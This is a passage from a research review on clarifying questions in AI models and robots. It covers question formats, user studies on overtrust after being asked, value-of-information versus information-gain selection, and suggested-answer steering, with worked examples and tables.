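Prominent marks received more responses than quiet ones (50% against 37%), and participants found both about equally welcome. Participants acted on 24% of marks the first time they appeared, but on only 13 to 15% of those that reappeared after being passed over. Repetition may not have caused the drop, because participants had already answered the marks they most wanted to answer. In interviews, several participants said they wanted fewer marks as the page neared completion, but some also welcomed new ones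 after changing something.

Participants liked marks that proposed alternatives better than marks that only showed uncertainty. Nine votes were for more sets of alternatives and none for fewer, while 6 of 11 votes on a wavy underline were for dropping it. What the system asked mattered as well as how often it asked. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions", and in the robot study by Bıyık and colleagues, people similarly preferred questions with clearly different options.

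Kim and colleagues also suggest that reactions to being asked vary more between people than between tasks. For each measure, they calculated η², the share of the variation accounted for by grouping sessions by person or by task. With only three sessions per person, some differences between people would appear by chance. If the measures were pure noise, the expected share would be (number of groups − 1) / (number of sessions − 1), which is 11/35 for the 12 people and 2/35 for the three tasks.

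| Measure | Explained by person | Explained by task |
|---|---|---|
| How welcome the questions were | 43% | 4% |
| Share of marks acted on | 48% | 3% |
| Satisfaction with the page | 47% | 5% |
| Typing instead of clicking | 35% | 15% |
| Expected from pure noise | 31% | 6% |

Chance could therefore explain most of the difference between the two columns, and none of the researchers' tests reached statistical significance. The interviews support the idea that people differ. One participant enjoyed the marks but rarely used them, while another preferred to type requests and used the marks for inspiration. But the study had only 12 volunteers, all from one university community and 8 of them trained in design or interface programming, so it can't show how large such differences are among users in general.

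A three-day follow-up had only three participants, each of whom used DITTO for six or seven sessions. After the third session, DITTO began adapting its marks to a profile of how each person liked to be asked. For two participants, their own earlier responses predicted their later feelings about the marks better than the pooled responses of all three did. A person's own responses were little or no better than the pooled ones at predicting whether that person would act on a mark. All three participants wanted to keep one profile across tasks and adjust it when necessary. For example, one wanted more questions for research and fewer when he preferred to leave decisions to the system.

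### Misplaced confidence after answering

Questions can leave users pleased with an assistant and less inclined to check its work. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday planning tasks, such as buying a smart lock or choosing a flat. The assistant recommended a plan to half of them straight away and asked the other half two questions first. Each question compared two options with a benefit and a drawback.

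Every task had three decisions, each with a firm requirement set by the instructions and one preference left open. In the smart lock task, for instance, installation had to happen within a week, but the user could either fit the lock or pay someone to do it. The researchers prepared four paragraphs for each decision. Each of the two possible preferences had one paragraph that met the requirement and one that broke it. A participant who chose to fit the lock might read a paragraph that recommended doing so but mentioned a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

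This design separates the requirement from the preference because the faulty recommendation broke a requirement but still followed the participant's answer. Its facts were correct, so people could find the problem by comparing the text with the requirements on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

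Each participant read one correct recommendation and two that each contained one violation. In the group that answered questions, one violation concerned a decision the assistant had asked about, and the other concerned a decision it hadn't asked about. Across the group, each of the 18 violations appeared equally often as each type, so differences between the types can't be due to some violations being easier to spot.

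| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds reading the recommendation | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Seconds evaluating it | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the user named the violation | 38% | 30% |
| Mental demand of evaluating (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

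All these differences were significant except those in naming the violation and in mental demand. Participants also rated the effort of answering the questions low, at 2.8 out of 7. People in Li and colleagues' experiment also found interactive methods less demanding than writing a prompt. A designer who looked only at mental demand would see no drawback to asking the questions.

People spent 46 seconds less in total on reading and evaluating after they answered questions. That figure doesn't include the time they spent answering, so the questions may not have saved any time overall.

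After participants were asked questions, their acceptance of correct recommendations rose by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. They were about as good at telling the two apart as before, but more willing to say yes. Some of this extra willingness was justified, because the assistant had to pick the open preferences at random when it didn't ask questions. Participants requested changes as a matter of taste in 19% of cases without questions, compared with 11% with them. Such requests could lead them to reject a faulty plan without noticing the fault, for example because they disliked the hotel.

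The clearest evidence of misplaced confidence comes from within the group that answered questions.

| Location of the violation | Accepted unchanged | User named the violation |
|---|---|---|
| In a decision the assistant had asked about | 60% | 23% |
| In a decision it had not asked about | 43% | 37% |
| Group without questions | 39% | 38% |

The drop in violations found was almost entirely in the decisions participants had just discussed with the assistant. They found about as many violations as the group without questions on decisions the assistant had not asked about. The questions were about preferences and gave no information on whether the plan met the requirements, but participants seem to have treated the whole decision as settled.

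Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Being asked may make people feel that the assistant has understood them, or a paragraph that matches their own choice may look right to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received. It could help to add a group in which the assistant follows preferences from an earlier questionnaire without asking again.

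Participants who answered questions felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7) and were more satisfied. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a standard trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. If M R and colleagues' trained assistant had a similar effect, some people may have stopped because they felt understood, before mentioning everything that mattered. They never saw the assistant's description, so they couldn't check this feeling against it.

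The plans were also hypothetical. People might read more carefully before spending their own money, although 143 of the 180 said they always or often check details when they use AI in daily life.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own work most thoroughly in the areas it has asked about, since users are least likely to find errors there. It could also ask users to compare the finished plan with their requirements. They tested neither idea. The first would require little from the user beyond some waiting, while the second adds another question, which takes time and patience.

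## Choosing and combining formats within one conversation

Most of the systems described so far use a single question format throughout, but the best format can change during a conversation. At first, a system may have too little information to write a good edge case. Later, only one narrow uncertainty may remain, and an open question about it would waste the user's time. To switch between formats, the system needs a common scale for comparing them.

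### Four formats on one scale

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that chooses both the format and the content of each question. It can ask a person to demonstrate a movement, perform a movement and let the person correct it, show two movements and ask which is better, or perform one and ask whether it was good.

INQUIRE treats every answer as a choice of some movements over others. A demonstration ranks the movement shown above all the others possible from the same starting position. A correction ranks the corrected movement above the robot's attempt, and a comparison ranks one option above the other. A yes ranks the robot's movement above all the alternatives, and a no ranks the alternatives above it. For a user with weights θ, the probability of an answer is

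P(answer | θ) = Σ e^(β · θ · φ(t)) over accepted movements / Σ e^(β · θ · φ(t)) over accepted and rejected movements

Here φ(t) lists the features of movement t, and β sets how consistently the user chooses. For a comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β added. The robot samples possible movements and possible weights, and uses the formula to find the question with the highest expected information gain in each format. It then chooses the format with the highest value of

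expected information gain / log(cost)

In their tests, Fitzgerald and colleagues used example costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no judgement. The logarithm makes these differences much smaller, as the following calculation with invented information gains shows.

| Format | Cost | Expected gain | Gain / cost | Gain / log(cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
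| Demonstration | 20 | 2.0 bits | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.2 bits | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Comparison | 10 | 0.9 bits | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Yes/no judgement | 5 | 0.6 bits | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Dividing by the cost favours the yes/no judgement, while INQUIRE's rule, which divides by the logarithm of the cost, favours the demonstration. INQUIRE's rule also depends on the unit of cost. If a designer measured the same costs in units five times as large, the yes/no judgement would have a cost of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the rule would require dividing by zero. A designer who wants bits per second should divide by the time in seconds, not by its logarithm.

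Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza, with up to 20 questions each. When all formats counted as equal effort for the user, the robot asked for one demonstration in three of the problems and then almost only for comparisons. In the fourth, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons.

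A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person picks one movement out of many. But the robot can't choose what the person demonstrates, and a second demonstration from the same position would probably look like the first. With comparisons, the robot can choose each new pair to address whatever is still uncertain. When Fitzgerald and colleagues took into account the effort of answering each type of question, the robot asked for more yes/no judgements. Depending on the problem, it asked for them at the start, in the middle or throughout.

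On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned more accurate weights and performed better than robots that used only one of the four formats. It also learned more for the same total user effort. Its advantage was clearest when every question started from the same position, which is when repeated demonstrations are least useful.

A simulated teacher who made no mistakes answered all the questions, but real people's errors depend on the format, as Fitzgerald and colleagues point out. An imperfect demonstration is still roughly right, while a mistaken yes or no means the opposite of what the person intended. INQUIRE uses the same β for every format, so with real people it would probably overrate yes/no judgements. Realistic costs are also hard to set. In Cakmak and Thomaz's robot study, people took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to judge a movement, but only 1.8 times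 as long counting the time the robot took to ask.

### Asking about the difference between two candidates

INQUIRE needs a list of numerical features, which suits movements better than preferences with exceptions and conditions. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences in words instead. Its robot puts groceries into a fridge, and the user gives two demonstrations before the robot asks any questions.

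1. A language model writes five candidate descriptions of the user's preference that fit the demonstrations.
2. For each of the ten possible pairs of candidates, a model writes two yes/no questions, which makes 20 in total.
3. Another model plays a user with each of the five preferences and estimates how likely that user is to answer yes to each question.
4. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the candidates' probabilities. It repeats this until it has a plan that is good enough for all the plausible candidates.

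Wang and colleagues observed that the model often asked about a specific difference between two candidates instead of asking which one was better. They allowed only yes/no questions and didn't test the two kinds against each other, but a calculation shows why the specific question may be more useful. Suppose all five candidates are equally likely and the robot asks whether A is better than B. Users who want A or B have a clear answer, but if those who want one of the other three answer at random, the expected gain is 0.4 bits of information. A question such as "Should fruit go on the top shelf?" has a clear answer for all five, and yields 0.97 bits if two candidates imply yes and three imply no. It is also quicker to read than two complete descriptions.

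In 100 simulated test cases, APRICOT found a preference that led to a correct plan 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that wrote its own questions and decided when to stop reached 39%, and one that also had the list of candidate preferences reached 43%. These two asked about 7.7 and 4.0 questions, calculated from the reductions that Wang and colleagues report. Without any questions, accuracy was 35%.

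All the models dated from 2023 and 2024, and many of the 42 failures were due to their mistakes. In nine cases, the language model playing the user answered a question wrongly. In eleven, none of the five candidates matched the true preference, so no question could have identified it. For the more complex preferences, asking more questions lowered accuracy, probably because each answer was another chance for error. Preparing the first question took almost ten minutes, although later ones appeared almost instantly.

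With APRICOT, a robot stops asking questions once it has a good enough plan. For each candidate preference, a plan's disadvantage is how far its score falls below that of the best plan available. The robot stops asking if some plan has an expected disadvantage of 0.07 or less. Suppose it has six items to put away and a plan that is perfect for four of five equally likely candidates. If the plan misplaces two items for the fifth, its expected disadvantage is 1/5 × 2/6 = 0.067, and the robot goes ahead. If it misplaces three, the expected disadvantage is 0.1, and the robot asks a question.

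### Informative questions that change nothing

APRICOT uses the quality of its plans to decide whether to ask, but it uses only information gain to decide what to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a single measure for both decisions. The value of information, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, is the improvement in the outcome that an answer can be expected to bring:

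gain(q) = E[ maxₐ E(r(a) | answer to q) ] − maxₐ E(r(a))

Here r(a) is the reward for action a. The first term is the expected reward if the assistant hears the answer and then picks the best action, and the second is the expected reward if it acts now. A question is worth asking only if this gain outweighs the burden of asking it.

Suppose an assistant has to book one of two restaurants. The user is equally likely to be vegetarian or not. A vegetarian would rate the Italian restaurant at 0.9 and the Thai one at 0.6, and anyone else would rate them at 0.8 and 0.7. But the Italian restaurant is upstairs, and one user in ten needs step-free access. Those users would rate it at 0, but their rating of the Thai restaurant wouldn't change. The assistant can ask about diet or access.

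| Question | Expected information gain | Expected rating if the assistant books now | Expected rating after the answer | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you vegetarian? | 1 bit | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Do you need step-free access? | 0.47 bits | 0.765 | 0.83 | 0.065 |

The Italian restaurant is the better choice whether or not the user is vegetarian, so the first answer has no value, even though it provides a full bit of information. The second answer provides less than half as much information, but one time in ten it prevents a useless booking. If asking a question subtracts 0.02 on this scale, the assistant should ask only about access, but if it subtracts 0.1, the assistant should book the Italian restaurant without asking.

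APRICOT's rules would handle this example differently. The lowest expected disadvantage is 0.065, which is also the most the assistant could gain by learning both facts. The assistant would book at once with APRICOT's threshold of 0.07, but with a threshold of 0.05 it would keep asking, starting with the question about vegetarian food because that yields more bits of information.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that expected information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are the same when the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the user's true intent and there is no penalty for asking questions. Choosing questions by information gain therefore makes sense when knowing the user's intent is itself the goal, or when every detail of that intent affects the result.

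They also prove that an answer can't lower the expected reward if the assistant interprets it correctly and keeps the same available actions, since the assistant can still do what it would have done without the answer. This guarantee doesn't hold if the assistant misinterprets the answer. In Li and colleagues' email task, users' own descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse.

Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to estimate the value of a question. Given an ambiguous request, the model writes five guesses about what the user means and five possible questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the user's answer, drafts the response it would then give and scores the draft. REVOIR asks the best question if its expected score, minus a penalty for the messages, is higher than the expected score for responding straight away.

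Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that chooses questions by information gain. They tested both on factual questions with several valid interpretations, and a language model played the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the results depended on how long messages could be before they were penalized.

| Limit on message length | Method | Questions | Correctness of the final response (0–1) |
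|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Tightest | Information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Loosest | REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Loosest | Information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The differences in correctness are small, although even a model that was given the right answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.62. REVOIR's main benefit is that it stops asking sooner when it is allowed enough questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort, and the extra reasoning did not make it better at recognising when it needed to ask.

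REVOIR accounts only crudely for the effort a question takes. It applies no penalty to messages up to a set number of words, so a short yes/no question and a short open question may be treated the same, even though people in the study by Kwon and colleagues took 3.4 times as long to answer the open ones. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the Thai restaurant were the better choice only for people who love spicy food and have plenty of time. If neither answer alone would change the booking, REVOIR would value both questions at zero, even though the two answers together could change it.

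An assistant can also act first and let the user correct the result, which makes its first attempt a generated example. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections, REVOIR with the small Llama model relied on them and asked fewer questions. It needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation and scored 0.57, compared with 6.9 and 0.58 for the other version at its best setting for information gain.

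### Questions with suggested answers

Acting first is a poor strategy if the attempt takes a long time. A deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report, may work for half an hour before the user sees that it misunderstood the request. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask questions before such an agent starts.

The training conversations use focused questions with suggested answers. In one example, the user wants a report on how several firms use AI. One question is whether to focus on the firms' external activities and market offerings or on their internal strategy and development. If the user chooses the internal focus, the next question is whether strategic directions or talent development programmes matter more. Most questions in this example have two suggested answers. Each answer narrows the topic, as in a series of yes/no questions,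 but the user doesn't have to know in advance how the topic might be divided.

Questions from the trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved the reports of all four research agents that Luo and colleagues tested. The average score of OpenAI's agent, for example, rose from 36.6 to 44.9 out of 100. It rose to only 40.3 when a separate model asked questions following OpenAI's own guidelines. However, Luo and colleagues had removed details from the requests, and the simulated user could supply them when asked. They tested only one agent with the original requests, and its score rose only from 45.2 to 46.8.

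These results don't show how much the suggested answers contributed. Luo and colleagues removed parts of the training data, the reward and the training procedure to see what mattered, but they didn't compare the same questions with and without suggestions.

Suggestions probably save time because choosing one is easier than composing an answer. But two ten-word suggestions would take longer to read than "yes" and "no", so the saving would be smaller than Kwon and colleagues measured for yes/no questions. People also seem to like choosing from alternatives, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

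The choice of suggestions matters too. *IQA* (2020) describes a system that turns a question into a formal query and offers the user possible interpretations to choose from. In its evaluation, which included a user study, choosing these options by a score called option gain led to more satisfied users and more correct queries than choosing them only for efficiency.

Suggestions can also steer people. Survey researchers call this directive bias, or a framing effect, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) lists reducing it as one advantage of open questions. In the programming study by Fakhoury and colleagues, a correct suggestion seems to have kept people from making a common mistake, but a wrong one might have misled them just as easily.

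Adding an "other" option to a list doesn't solve the problem of users choosing a listed answer they don't want. Suppose a question offers A, B and a box for typing another answer, and 40% of users want A, 30% want B and 30% want something else. If half of this last group click A or B because it is easier than typing, and split evenly between the two, 47.5% of users will choose A and 37.5% will choose B. The system will then have the wrong preference for 15% of users, with no record of which ones.

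The experiments with IntentRL could not detect such an effect, because Luo and colleagues had the simulated user answer only from a fixed list of wishes, which no suggestion could change. In training, many of the suggestions also came from the criteria for scoring the reports. This helps the model ask about things that raise a report's score, but a real user might accept a suggestion because it sounds thorough and end up with a report on something they didn't need.

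In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the assistant asked questions with two options each, and people overlooked more errors in the decisions it had asked about. The experiment tested the effect of being asked, but no group answered the same questions without the options. To measure how much suggested options steer people, an experiment could randomly assign people to see them or not, then check which finished result they prefer.

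### Which format should come first?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that the best type of feedback may depend on the task, the user and the learner, and may change as the learner improves. It also describes systems that let the user choose the type. That choice can be informative too. If a user could have approved a movement with one click but made the effort to correct it, the system learns that the movement was not good enough, beyond what the correction itself shows.

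The closest thing to a test of a fixed order is the experiment comparing INQUIRE with DemPref, an older method that collects three demonstrations and then uses only comparisons. INQUIRE did better on average, which Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute to its ability to adapt. But DemPref chooses its comparisons by volume removal, which Bıyık and colleagues criticised for favouring pairs people can't tell apart, so its comparisons may have been worse. INQUIRE also followed almost the same order as DemPref in three of the four problems, with one demonstration instead of three. A fixed rule of one demonstration followed by well-chosen comparisons might have worked about as well in those three, but Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

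IntentRL's training conversations move from basic constraints to deeper preferences, and some questions appear only after the user has answered an earlier one. When Luo and colleagues removed this structure, the average report score fell from 43.7 to 39.6, about the same as with no questions. But this also removed most of the training conversations, so the drop may have little to do with the order of the questions.

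For language-model assistants, a natural plan is to start with an open question and ask about edge cases later. The open answer can reveal concerns the system would not have asked about, and questions about edge cases can then clarify what the answer left unclear. Some earlier results fit this plan. Written answers helped the design system LILO most in the first rounds, and a mix of question types helped the investment adviser GUIDE only in the early turns.

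The reverse order, with examples first, might also work. If the prompt writers in Li and colleagues' experiment had seen a few articles before writing, they might have remembered more of their interests, but they might also have written only about the topics in those articles.

Starting with open questions is therefore plausible but untested, since none of these experiments compared the two orders.
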